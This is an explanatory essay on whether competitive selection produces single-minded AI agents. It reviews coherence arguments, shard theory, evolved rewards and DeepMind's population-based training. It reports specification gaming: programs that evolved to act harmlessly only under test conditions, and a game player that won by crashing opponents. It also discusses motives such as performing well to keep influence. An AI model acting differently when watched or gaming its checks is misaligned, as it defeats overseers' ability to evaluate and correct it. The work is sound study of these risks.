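# What selection favors in competing AI agents: evidence from population-based training, agent leagues and simulated economies

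## The claim that competition produces single-minded agents, and how to test it

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts over many steps toward some result. Researchers have long trained and tested such agents in populations. In some, learning programs are copied and mutated. In others, game-playing programs compete in leagues, or language models run small simulated businesses against each other. The agents that do better often become the parents of the next round. People who study AI safety disagree about what this selection produces, and in particular about whether it produces agents that pursue a single goal.

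Competition might be expected to produce single-minded agents because an agent that works against its own ends wastes effort. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares such an agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives, so that one week it tries to expand into textiles and the next it cuts everything outside its central business. A rival with one settled plan does more with the same resources, so it wins the customers, matches or computing time. After enough rounds of competition, most of the remaining agents should have *coherence*, meaning that their choices across situations all fit one stable set of goals. A stronger version of the forecast predicts *single-minded pursuit*, in which an agent pursues one goal over a long horizon and has few other values or constraints that it keeps when they hinder that goal.

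If competition does produce single-minded agents, a small error in an agent's goal is dangerous because nothing else in the agent counteracts it. There are also reasons to expect plenty of competition. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a trading bot that outperforms human traders although its creators cannot say why it is profitable. Firms that refuse to delegate to such systems lose ground to competitors that do.

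### The money pump

The formal argument behind the forecast uses the money pump, a device from decision theory. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit to swap what it holds for something it prefers. It starts with C and 100 units. A trader offers it B for C, then A for B, then C for A, and the agent pays 1 unit each time. After these three trades it holds C again and has 97 units. After ten such cycles it has C and 70 units. An agent that ranked A above B and B above C would have paid twice, stopped at A, and kept 98 units.

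Circular preferences are the simplest way to lose like this. As a general remedy, decision theorists propose maximizing expected utility, which means assigning a number to every outcome, weighting the numbers by their probabilities, and choosing the option with the highest average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent fits this description exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires that the agent's preference between two options stays the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no odds could balance them.

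The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied the idea to AI in 2007 and 2008. Riley Harris's *Summary* of a later paper by the philosopher Adam Bales splits the resulting argument into three claims: AI will avoid being exploited, avoiding this means maximizing expected utility, and people can predict what an expected utility maximizer will do.

The money pump also requires someone to offer the trades in the right order, or an agent with circular preferences loses nothing. Competition is supposed to supply that trader, since rivals have a reason to look for chances to exploit the agent.

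### Objections, and what survives them

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that maximizing expected utility does not imply having goals, because any behavior maximizes expected utility under some utility function. Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches, and define U(h, a) as 1 if the robot takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The robot gets the highest possible score at every step, so it is a perfect maximizer, yet nobody would say it has a goal. Even the agent that paid away 30 units may have wanted that exact sequence of trades. Grace, who sets out Shah's objection before answering it, gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, which does not make the airline a money pump. To conclude that an agent is goal-directed, one needs the further premise that it cares about outcomes, which the theorem does not provide.

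Grace answers that coherence can matter by making some behavior more likely, even if it makes none impossible. She adds that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes $1 off for agreeing to go only in the evenings. If the assistant cares about the user's money, it has spent an extra dollar on nothing and has a reason to change.

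Grace lists three ways such a reason could take effect. The agent may reform itself, the process that produces the agent may reform it, or the agent may lose to more coherent competitors. Grace works through the first and expects the other two to be similar, but says they still need thinking through. Experiments on populations of agents bear on the second and third. Grace also leaves open how strong the force is, and notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

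Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, criticizes the mathematical argument instead. The theorems that AI safety writers cite either don't involve exploitation or assume part of what they are supposed to prove. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, connects the axioms to expected utility but doesn't cover what happens to an agent that violates them. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that such an agent can be exploited, but Thornley thinks they fail to establish the Completeness axiom.

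An agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, the agent has a *preferential gap*, and its preferences are incomplete. A money pump could exploit this gap by offering to trade the egg and dollar for a later choice between the album and the egg alone. An agent that accepts the trade and then picks the egg ends up a dollar short. Its preferences allow this but don't force it. The agent can avoid the loss by never taking an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down, which here means taking the album. Thornley shows that this policy blocks every money pump for Completeness and never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided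 that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backward from the later ones.

The policy does not rescue the circular agent. After swapping C for B, the agent would have to refuse A because it likes A less than C, even though it prefers A to the B it now holds. So the 30-unit loss stands, and the result is narrower than Thornley's title suggests. Some incoherence leads to losses, but one important kind need not. Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* likewise concludes that the argument that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation fails, though the failure is instructive.

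The claim survives as an empirical forecast that competition will produce single-minded agents. A money pump tests an agent against its own preferences, whereas competition selects agents by an external measure, such as wins, money or copies. Competition therefore eliminates the twitching robot, which earns nothing, whatever utility function we assign to it. But it does not eliminate an agent with a dozen half-connected motives that happens to earn a great deal.

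### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner described such an agent. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, describes human values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that past rewards have formed and particular contexts activate. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds, and the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the idea of telling a joke, grow stronger and generalize. This forms a friendship shard, which affects decisions when friends are around but has little effect when the person is doing a tax return. *Shard Theory*, an overview from the same research program, extends the account to all reinforcement learners, including artificial ones.

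*Is strong coherence anti-natural* defines an agent as strongly coherent if it comes close to always choosing the action with the highest expected value under a single fixed utility function over states of the world. It argues that humans and animals are not strongly coherent, and suggests that learned agents in general may not be either.

On this view, competition could change the weights of the shards for a very long time without merging them. Shards that hurt the agent's performance too much would weaken, and those that improved it would strengthen. Competition would not force the surviving shards to form a single goal unless the agent faced a situation in which their disagreement made it lose.

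### Criterion, reward and goal

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using the word "goal" for three different things. The first is the *selection criterion*, or fitness, which is the measured outcome that determines which agents a process copies. The second is the *internal reward*, the signal that an agent's own learning maximizes. The third is whatever the trained *policy*, the learned rule that turns observations into actions, steers toward.

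A firm might run fifty trading agents and each month copy the ten that earned most. Monthly earnings are the selection criterion, and the score each agent learns from after every trade is its internal reward. One agent may have learned to buy whatever rose yesterday. In a rising market, the criterion, the reward and this learned rule all favor the same trades, so nobody can tell them apart. When the market turns, the agent keeps buying whatever rose yesterday while its score and earnings both fall.

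Evolution is the longest-running case of selection by a strong criterion, yet it did not give organisms that criterion as their single goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats an organism's instincts as internal stand-ins for the demands of natural selection. A sweet taste, for example, usually indicates food but occasionally a poisonous fruit. Selection removed organisms that made such mistakes systematically and added more and finer stand-ins, which never merged into one utility function. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) distinguishes the single end of persisting and replicating, which operates across generations, from the many things an organism regulates within its lifetime, such as its temperature and acidity.

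This is decent evidence against the forecast, but it has one large gap. Evolution could not give animals a direct signal of their fitness, whereas an engineer can reward an agent for the selection criterion itself. Even so, a single reward signal cannot express every set of preferences. The *Three Dogmas* paper cites a theorem by Bowling and colleagues that a suitable reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms: the four above and one about timing. One of these is completeness, so no such reward function can capture the preferences of an agent with Thornley's preferential gaps.

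A criterion can also favor conduct that looks inconsistent from close up. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) adopts an evolutionary model from Brennan and Lo in which selection favors whatever maximizes the long-run growth of a *lineage*, meaning a population of copies of one agent. Take some invented numbers. All the copies in a large lineage face the same weather each round, sunny 70 percent of the time, and each copy bets on sun or rain without seeing the forecast. A right bet leaves three copies and a wrong bet leaves none. Betting on sun every time has the best average, 2.1 copies per agent per round, and the whole lineage dies in the first rain. If each copy bets on sun with probability 0.7, the lineage multiplies by 2.1 in sunshine and by 0.9 in rain, so its long-run growth factor is

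2.1^0.7 × 0.9^0.3 ≈ 1.63 per round.

The gamblers inherit the field. Someone who watched a single copy would see an agent that cannot make up its mind.

### Selection, learning, and mere competition

Selection copies some variants in a population and removes others according to how they perform. Learning from reward works inside one agent, by strengthening whatever preceded the reward, and needs no population. Competition by itself does neither. Two finished chess programs can play each other for a year without either one changing. Many systems combine these processes. For example, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from reward inside a growing pool of rival agents. It is hard to tell which process produced a particular trait in an agent from such a system.

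The standard conditions for selection come from biology. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gives three:

- variation: individuals differ in form, physiology or behavior;
- differential propagation: the variants survive and reproduce at different rates;
- heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

A population evolves as long as these conditions hold, whatever the mechanism of inheritance. Lewontin adds that selection doesn't require scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they need undergo selection if one divides faster, even though neither takes anything from the other. The chess programs are the opposite case, since they compete but aren't under selection.

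Lewontin's conditions apply to anything that varies and reproduces, so Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies them to AI and argues that selection will favor selfish systems. Applying them in an experiment requires identifying what the process copies, which may be the weights of a neural network, the settings of a reward function, or a paragraph of instructions. Selection can change only what varies and is passed on. If every agent has the same fixed reward, selection cannot narrow it, so the fact that it stays broad is not evidence for or against the claim that competition produces single-minded agents.

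*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) isolates selection from the other processes. Its language-model agents differ only in their written instructions, receive no feedback, keep no memory, and never learn how the market pays, so changes in the population don't come from agents pursuing the selection criterion. A neutral condition removes agents at random, because copying with changes can push a population in some direction even without selection. A trend that appears in both conditions may result from the copying rather than from selection.

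### Four signs of single-minded pursuit

If competition does produce single-minded agents, certain changes should show up as selection proceeds.

1. Internal rewards narrow to the selected outcome. Designers often add *shaping rewards*, small frequent payments for intermediate events such as picking up a useful object, because the final outcome is too rare to learn from. Where selection can adjust these payments, they should shrink relative to the payment for winning. If they persist or multiply, that counts against the claim.

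2. Horizons lengthen. A learning agent typically multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37 percent of its face value, and at 0.999 for 90 percent. Selection for long-range pursuit should push γ upward where γ can vary. A modest rise may reflect only the length of the game.

3. Agents drop constraints when they cost something. An agent that never lies, in a setting where lying gains nothing, has passed no test. The informative case has a price attached to the constraint and a comparison with a population that faces no selection, since careless copying can lose a rule as well.

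4. Agents pursue the same goal consistently in new situations. Here the single-minded agent and the bundle of shards should come apart most clearly, because an unfamiliar setting may activate some shards and leave others idle.

Each sign is a comparison, either between earlier and later agents or between agents with and without selection. That matters because *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If so, no experiment can measure how single-minded an agent is in absolute terms, though it can still show that γ went up or that a rule against lying disappeared. Levine, who is more hopeful about definitions, also treats agency as a matter of degree, with a thermostat low on the scale and a chess engine higher.

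The list omits winning because an agent may win by being faster or better at arithmetic, and because selection acts on behavior, which very different motives can produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three kinds of motive that can score equally well in training. An agent may seek reward or selection. It may want something else in the distant future and perform well now to keep its influence. Or it may have a patchwork of narrow motives, including rote habits and rules about particular acts, that together yield the rewarded behavior. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that agents that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different results in deployment, depending on their motives.

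The first of these essays gives a reason to think the patchwork will eventually lose. An agent with piecemeal motives has no suitable habit each time it meets a new training environment. If it still knows which actions would score well, training will strengthen a more general motive that leads to those actions. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one narrow motive for each would be enough. The outcome therefore depends largely on how varied the contests are. An experiment that runs the same game ten thousand times puts almost no pressure on a patchwork, even if the competition is fierce.

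Selfishness and coherence are separate traits, though they are easy to confuse because both sound like ruthlessness. Hendrycks defines selfish behavior as behavior that increases an organism's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the organism intends it. The lancet liver fluke, for example, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both. This is clearly selfish by that definition, but it requires no long-term plan or consistent set of values. Conversely, an agent that spent decades consistently serving other people's welfare and gave away every resource it acquired would be highly coherent, yet it might leave no copies of itself. Evidence that selection has made a population more selfish is therefore not evidence that it has made the population more single-minded.

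## Evolutionary algorithms that breed learning agents

An evolutionary algorithm improves a population of candidate solutions by copying the better ones with random changes. The computer scientist John Holland described the best-known kind, the genetic algorithm, in the 1960s. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) summarizes it as a loop. A program starts with a random population, each member encoded as a string of symbols. In each pass through the loop, called a generation, it measures every member's fitness and lets the fitter ones leave more offspring. It changes the offspring by *mutation*, which alters single symbols at random, and by *crossover*, which exchanges parts of two parents' strings.

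If the members also learn during their lives, the loop has to separate what they inherit, what they learn and what the algorithm scores. *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes an experiment in which 100 simulated animals search a grid for food. Each animal inherits the connection weights of a small neural network that maps the distance and angle of the nearest food to the next move. During its life the animal also learns to predict what its sensors will register after each move, and its prediction errors adjust some of the weights. The algorithm scores only the food eaten, not the predictions. The best 20 animals leave five copies each of the weights they were born with, so they don't pass on what they learned, and five random changes supply new variation. Populations that learned to predict found more food than populations that didn't learn, and improved faster over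 the generations.

Learning can still influence what later generations inherit. In a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, a network has 20 possible connections, and only one of about a million combinations works. Each gene either fixes a connection as present or absent or leaves it for the individual to guess, with 1,000 guesses per lifetime. Individuals that guess the solution sooner leave more offspring, so correct fixed connections accumulate and leave less to guess. Evolution found fully correct networks this way, but never did when individuals couldn't learn. Biologists call this gradual replacement of learned traits by inherited ones the Baldwin effect.

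### Inherited goals and learned actions

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman let agents' goals evolve. The agents move around a grid that holds plants to eat, predators, trees to hide in and walls. Each agent has two small networks. The *evaluation network* scores the agent's situation from what it currently senses, and its weights stay fixed for life. The *action network* chooses the next move, and its weights change with experience. If the evaluation rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after a step toward a plant, the agent becomes more likely to make that move in similar circumstances, and if the evaluation falls, it becomes less likely to. The agent therefore inherits its goals and its initial behavior, and learning changes only the behavior. According to Montana State University lecture notes titled *Chapter 3*, the genome codes the two networks'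 84 weights in 4 bits each.

These agents reproduce once they have stored enough energy and die if they starve or meet a predator, so their fitness depends on what happens during their lives, not on an assigned score.

Ackley and Littman compared how long populations survived under five conditions: evolution and learning together, evolution alone, learning alone, fixed random weights, and random wandering. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, followed closely by those that only learned. Those that only evolved died out much sooner. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) point out in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* that the original paper gives no variances or significance tests. They rebuilt the simulated world and ran every condition 4,000 times, stopping each run at 2,000 steps.

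| Condition | Mean survival of the population (steps) | Runs with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 133 |
| Random walk | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

The top of the ranking matches the original, but populations that inherited goals as well as learning survived only about 60 steps longer than those that only learned, and populations that bred without learning did worse than agents that wandered at random. Evolution has little time to work in 2,000 steps. How the agent represented its policy mattered more than inheritance. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, populations that evolved and learned became more skilled, surviving another 202 steps on average.

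Mitchell and Forrest report that in the early generations of long runs of the original experiment, the genes that made being near food rewarding stayed nearly constant across the population, while the genes for initial actions varied. Later this reversed because approaching food had become an inborn habit. Agents no longer needed the inherited goal to learn it, so the goal genes began to vary. Ackley and Littman called a related effect *shielding*, in which a well-adapted inborn action network protects a badly adapted learning system from selection.

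Competition preserved the goal only while the goal still affected behavior. This counts against the idea that selection steadily improves agents' goals, and it shows why good behavior is poor evidence of good goals. An agent from the late generations approaches food reliably, but if its world changed and it had to relearn, a decayed evaluation network would guide the relearning. Agents can instead revise their rewards during their lifetimes. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated a population with such an algorithm, and the population abandoned a behavior that its rewards had initially encouraged when survival required the change.

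### The best reward for a limited agent

Ackley and Littman let goals evolve without asking which goals would be best. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made that question precise. Take an agent A with a fixed way of learning, a set R of internal rewards it could have, a distribution P of worlds it might be born into, and a fitness function F that scores a whole life. The *optimal reward* is

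r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], with M drawn from P and h drawn from ⟨A(r), M⟩.

Here M is one world and h is the history of an agent that spends its life in M learning from reward r. The formula gives the reward whose learners have the highest average fitness across many worlds. The agent never sees F. One candidate in R is the *fitness-based reward*, which rewards the agent exactly when its fitness rises. Since R includes this reward, the optimal reward must do at least as well, but whether any reward does better is an open question.

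In the first test world, food is in one corner of a grid and water in another. An agent gains fitness for each step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step after a drink. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards. The best one penalized the agent 0.05 per step for being both hungry and thirsty, but only 0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one also penalized thirst. Fitness peaked when thirst added 0.04 to the penalty, and under rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive, agents drank so often that they ate too little.

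*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, uses a second simulated world to show why a reward for fitness alone can fail. A bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and once the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it stands on the same square. It counts how often each outcome has followed each of its actions, and plans using these counts as a model of the world.

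The model predicts from the bird's current observation alone, but accurate predictions would also require remembering which corridors the bird has checked since its last meal. Without that memory, the model predicts worms in places where the bird has found them before, including the place it has just emptied. When eating is the only source of reward, the bird bases its plans on these nonexistent worms and gets stuck. It eats an average of 1.1 worms in a life of 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for a bird that moves at random.

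The alternative rewards add a bonus of 1 − 1/c for an action the bird last took c steps ago from the same square. Repeating a move immediately earns nothing, and repeating it after 20 steps earns 0.95. The best mixture gave this bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. With this mixture, the bird went systematically from corridor to corridor and ate 408.7 worms, although its model was as wrong as before. The bonus has to last for the bird's whole life because the worm keeps moving. Strict shaping rewards, which speed up learning without changing the best policy, couldn't have achieved this.

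By the first of the four signs, competition among such birds would select against single-mindedness, because a lineage rewarded only for eating would lose to one rewarded mostly for variety. But Singh and colleagues found these rewards by trying candidates almost exhaustively, so their results show which rewards selection would favor, not that evolution would find them. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) partly addressed this by evolving reward functions as small programs, which outperformed the task's own reward. Population-based training later applied the same idea to much larger agents. The discount factor stayed at 0.99 in both of the worlds above, so the experiments cannot show whether selection lengthens horizons.

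### What happens as the limits lift

If the bird could remember which corridors it had checked, it would not need a taste for variety. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue more generally, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, that rewards other than fitness help because they compensate for something the agent lacks, such as memory, foresight, an accurate model or time to learn. They also compared the bird with one that keeps track of where the worm could be. Over long runs, the bird that kept track ate 0.115 worms per step. The bird without this memory ate 0.075 with the best reward, about 65 percent as many, and practically none when rewarded only for eating.

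If their argument is right, rewards that differ from fitness should lose their advantage as an agent's limits disappear. Sorg and colleagues tested this by letting the bird see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. At a planning depth of 0, the bird moves at random whatever its reward. At intermediate depths, a bird rewarded only for eating often can't plan far enough ahead to find a reason to move, and the variety bonus helps a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. From depth 8 onward, the bird can always plan as far as the worm, and no other reward beats the one for eating. The extra reward therefore helps agents of middling ability most, and a very weak agent may benefit more from it after becoming somewhat better at planning.

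Finding a good reward also takes computation that an agent could use for planning. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) counted this computation as part of the agent's time for each decision. It compared a planner that used the designer's objective directly with an agent that used some of its time to adjust its own reward. One version of that agent used the method from *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010). In a small foraging world, adjusting the reward worked better when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, and using the designer's objective worked better when it had more. In a larger foraging world where the agent had a perfect model, this threshold was about 8 milliseconds. In a version with dark rooms, where the agent couldn't tell its exact position and its ready-made model was wrong, adjusting the reward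 gave a clear advantage only below about 2 milliseconds.

When agents had to learn their model of the larger world, those that adjusted their reward stayed ahead over the whole range, partly because the adjusted reward made them explore and so improved the model. They also stayed ahead in the board game Othello, where the objective was to win and the learned reward attached values to holding particular squares. That advantage remained as the time per move increased to roughly 0.15 seconds, the most that Bratman and colleagues tried.

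Extra planning time closed the gap when the agent started with a model, even a flawed one. Within the ranges tested, it did not close the gap when the agent had to learn its model, or in Othello. The evidence comes from small worlds and simple planners, but it is the most precise support so far for a limited form of the forecast of single-minded agents. In this form, competition should favor rewards close to the selection criterion once agents can model their world well enough to pursue the criterion directly.

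The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argue that an agent that fully understands how its world works does strictly better if it values only the number of its descendants than if it also values eating or sex. Intermediate rewards can mislead such an agent, which no longer needs them. A bird that plans perfectly but has a strong taste for variety would walk past worms. If the taste were weak and only decided between equally good routes, it would do no harm, and selection would not remove it. Selection acts more strongly against extra motives the more they reduce an agent's number of descendants, so even highly capable agents could keep many that rarely do harm.

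### Evolved risk aversion

An agent that maximizes its average payoff is indifferent between a sure payment of 1 and a coin flip between 0 and 2. Evolved agents often prefer the sure payment, and two experiments trace that preference to different causes.

Yael Niv and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, evolved the learning rules of simulated bumblebees that gathered nectar from two kinds of flower. The bees came to avoid the kind with variable contents, even when they had evolved in a world without risk. They avoid it because they learn quickly. Suppose blue flowers always hold 1 unit, and yellow ones hold 2 or nothing with equal probability. A bee that weights recent visits heavily stops visiting yellow flowers after an empty one, so it gets no new evidence to correct its low estimate. After a full flower it overestimates yellow, but it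 keeps visiting and soon corrects the error. Its underestimates of yellow therefore last longer than its overestimates. Quick learning helps the bees because the flowers' contents change, and their caution is a side effect. If yellow flowers were slightly better on average, the bees could collect less nectar because of this caution.

In *Risk sensitivity as an evolutionary adaptation* (2015), by Arend Hintze and colleagues, risk aversion is itself an adaptation. The simulated individuals inherit a strategy for choosing between gambles with equal average payoffs. A preference for safer gambles evolved only in populations of fewer than about 1,000, or in larger ones divided into groups of 150 or fewer. The gamble also had to be rare and have a large effect on the individual's fitness.

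Population size matters because an agent's success depends on its share of the next generation. In a population of ten where every agent leaves one offspring, each has a share of 10 percent. If one agent instead has an equal chance of leaving two offspring or none, its share is either 2/11 or zero, an average of 9.1 percent. The average drops, even though the agent still averages one offspring, because leaving two also raises the total to 11. In a population of 1,000, the same gamble lowers the expected share by only 0.1 percent of its value, too little for selection to act on reliably.

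Risk aversion maximizes long-run survival in small groups like these, and also when all copies of an agent share the same luck, as in the earlier example of betting on the weather. It is coherent in both cases, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow an agent to value a second unit less than the first. Hintze's cautious individuals therefore fit the axioms, but the bees fit them less well. Selection on total nectar made the bees good foragers but also slightly inconsistent, because a bee's preference between two flowers depends on the order in which it found nectar.

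### Passing the test

Selection also favors behavior that scores well on the chosen measure, even when it isn't what the researcher intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) collects cases from researchers who witnessed them. In one, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk, so he selected those that moved fastest over the ground. Some lineages evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, which gave them a high speed for as long as the test lasted.

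In a student tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, one evolved player often placed its mark very far from the rest of the game. Opponents that stored the board in memory tried to enlarge it to fit the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which gave the evolved player the win by forfeit.

The third case looks most like strategy. Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway, because the test environment had different inputs from the main one and programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test inputs. After Ofria made the inputs match, programs evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test.

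Ofria's programs had no internal reward and made no plans, though we would infer a hidden goal and an effort to protect it if a person behaved the same way. Mutations produced many different responses to the test, and only the programs that looked harmless survived it. So an agent that behaves well under inspection and differently elsewhere may be pursuing one goal in both settings, or it may have survived selection because the test didn't cover its behavior elsewhere. Telling these apart requires a third setting that played no part in selection, which is why the fourth sign is consistency in new situations.

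### Programs that language models write

Random mutation breaks most programs, so researchers have begun to let language models make the changes. *Digital Red Queen* (Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this with Core War, a programming game from the 1980s. Two or more short programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, and each is written to crash the others, for example by overwriting their code. In every round, a language model writes and revises warriors, and the algorithm keeps those that do best against the winners of all earlier rounds. The new winner then joins the opponents, so the contest becomes more varied.

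Kumar and colleagues tested the winners against human-written warriors that had played no part in their evolution. Later winners did better than earlier ones. Over successive rounds, winners from separate runs also grew more alike in their results against the human warriors, although their source code did not. Fixed habits of the language model that wrote the programs could make the runs similar from the start, but wouldn't by themselves explain why the results grew more similar.

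Independent runs did move toward general-purpose behavior, but only in their tactics. A warrior is a fixed piece of code for surviving and crashing others. It has no internal reward that could narrow, no discount factor that could rise, and no moral constraints that could weaken. Survival in the shared memory was the criterion throughout every run, so there was no variety of goals for selection to reduce. The growing list of opponents made narrow tricks less useful, much as the argument about varied training environments predicts for narrow motives. Testing whether motives change in the same way requires agents that can differ in what they value as well as in how they fight, for instance through inherited rewards or, in language-model agents, inherited system prompts.

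## Population-based training with evolved rewards

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers at DeepMind trained several populations of game-playing agents whose rewards could differ between agents and change through copying. These experiments give the most direct evidence on which motives selection favors, because the rewards depend on small sets of numbers that researchers can inspect at any point in training. The experiments used population-based training (PBT), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017 to tune *hyperparameters*, the settings of a learning algorithm that people otherwise choose by hand.

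### The training loop

One such setting is the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights of the network. Another is the entropy cost, which determines how strongly training encourages varied actions. The usual way to find good values is to train many agents separately and keep the best. PBT trains the agents together and revises their settings along the way, by repeating four steps:

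1. Train: each agent learns from its own reward for a set period.
2. Compare: the algorithm compares the agent's score with that of another agent in the population.
3. Copy: if the agent's score is clearly worse, the algorithm overwrites its network with the other agent's and passes on some or all of the other agent's settings.
4. Perturb: the algorithm changes some of the settings slightly at random, and the agent goes back to training.

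The copy includes everything the better agent has learned, whereas Nolfi and Floreano's simulated animals passed on only the weights they were born with. Copying the trained network saves a lot of training, but it makes it harder to tell which settings were useful, because a mediocre reward can spread if it belongs to an agent with a good network.

When the agents play against each other, the population also provides varied opponents. *Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, 2020) notes that this variety can keep agents from overfitting or settling early on a poor strategy, which sometimes happens when an agent plays only against itself.

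Reward weights can be among the settings that PBT tunes, and the rewards themselves are then under selection in Lewontin's sense.

### Capture the Flag

In the video game mode Capture the Flag, each of two teams has a flag in its base. A player scores a capture by carrying the opponents' flag home and touching its own flag, which must be in place. Players can also tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

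Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents to play this game in teams of two. *Science* published the work in 2019. The agents, called FTW ("For The Win"), saw only the pixels on a player's screen, and most maps were new to them. After training, they won more often than strong human players, though two professional game testers later found a way to beat a pair of them on one fixed map.

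An agent takes 4,500 actions per game, so it is very hard to tell from the final win or loss which of them mattered. The agents therefore learned from 13 events during the game. Nine were captures, pick-ups and returns of a flag by the agent, its teammate or the opponents. The other four were tagging an opponent and being tagged, each with or without a flag in hand. Every agent had its own weight for each event. The researchers fixed the signs, so that a capture by the agent's team always counted as good and a capture by the opponents as bad, and drew the starting sizes at random between 0.1 and 10.

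Training then had two levels:

inner level: choose the policy π to maximize E[Σ γ^t · w(ρ_t)]

outer level: choose w and φ to maximize P(the agent's team wins)

Here ρ_t is the event at step t, w(ρ_t) is the agent's weight for that event, γ is the discount factor, and φ stands for the other settings. Reinforcement learning handles the inner level and PBT handles the outer one. Only PBT uses the result of the game, when it decides which agents to copy. This setup is close to the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues, except that the rewards keep changing while the agents learn.

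To estimate who would win, Jaderberg and colleagues used Elo ratings, the system chess players use, and took a team's rating to be the sum of its players' ratings. If D is the difference between two teams' ratings, the stronger team wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Suppose two copies of one agent play two copies of an agent rated 100 points lower. Then D is 200, and the stronger pair wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76 percent. In a one-on-one match, the same 100-point gap would give the stronger agent a 64 percent chance of winning.

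The 2018 preprint sets the threshold for copying at 70 percent, but the wording is ambiguous. Read literally, it has an agent copy any rival it would beat less than 70 percent of the time, which includes many weaker ones. It probably means that an agent copies a rival that would beat it at least 70 percent of the time. This corresponds to a gap of about 74 points per player, so the weaker agent in the example would copy the stronger one's network, rewards and other settings. Each inherited reward weight would then have a 5 percent chance of changing by 20 percent, up or down, and the agent would play 1,000 games before it could change again.

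Every change multiplies a weight by 0.8 or 1.2, so selection could shrink a reward, such as the one for picking up a flag, but could not remove it or switch its sign. Selection also could not add a reward for winning, because the result of the game is not one of the 13 events. The first of the four signs, rewards that narrow to the selected outcome, could therefore appear only in a weaker form, as a shift of weight toward captures, which decide the match.

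### What evolved rewards added

Jaderberg and colleagues trained weaker versions of the agent to find out which parts of the method mattered. One version trained without a population, played only against itself, and received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned nothing. An otherwise identical agent that received Quake's standard points for game events did learn, so the first agent failed because it lacked those rewards.

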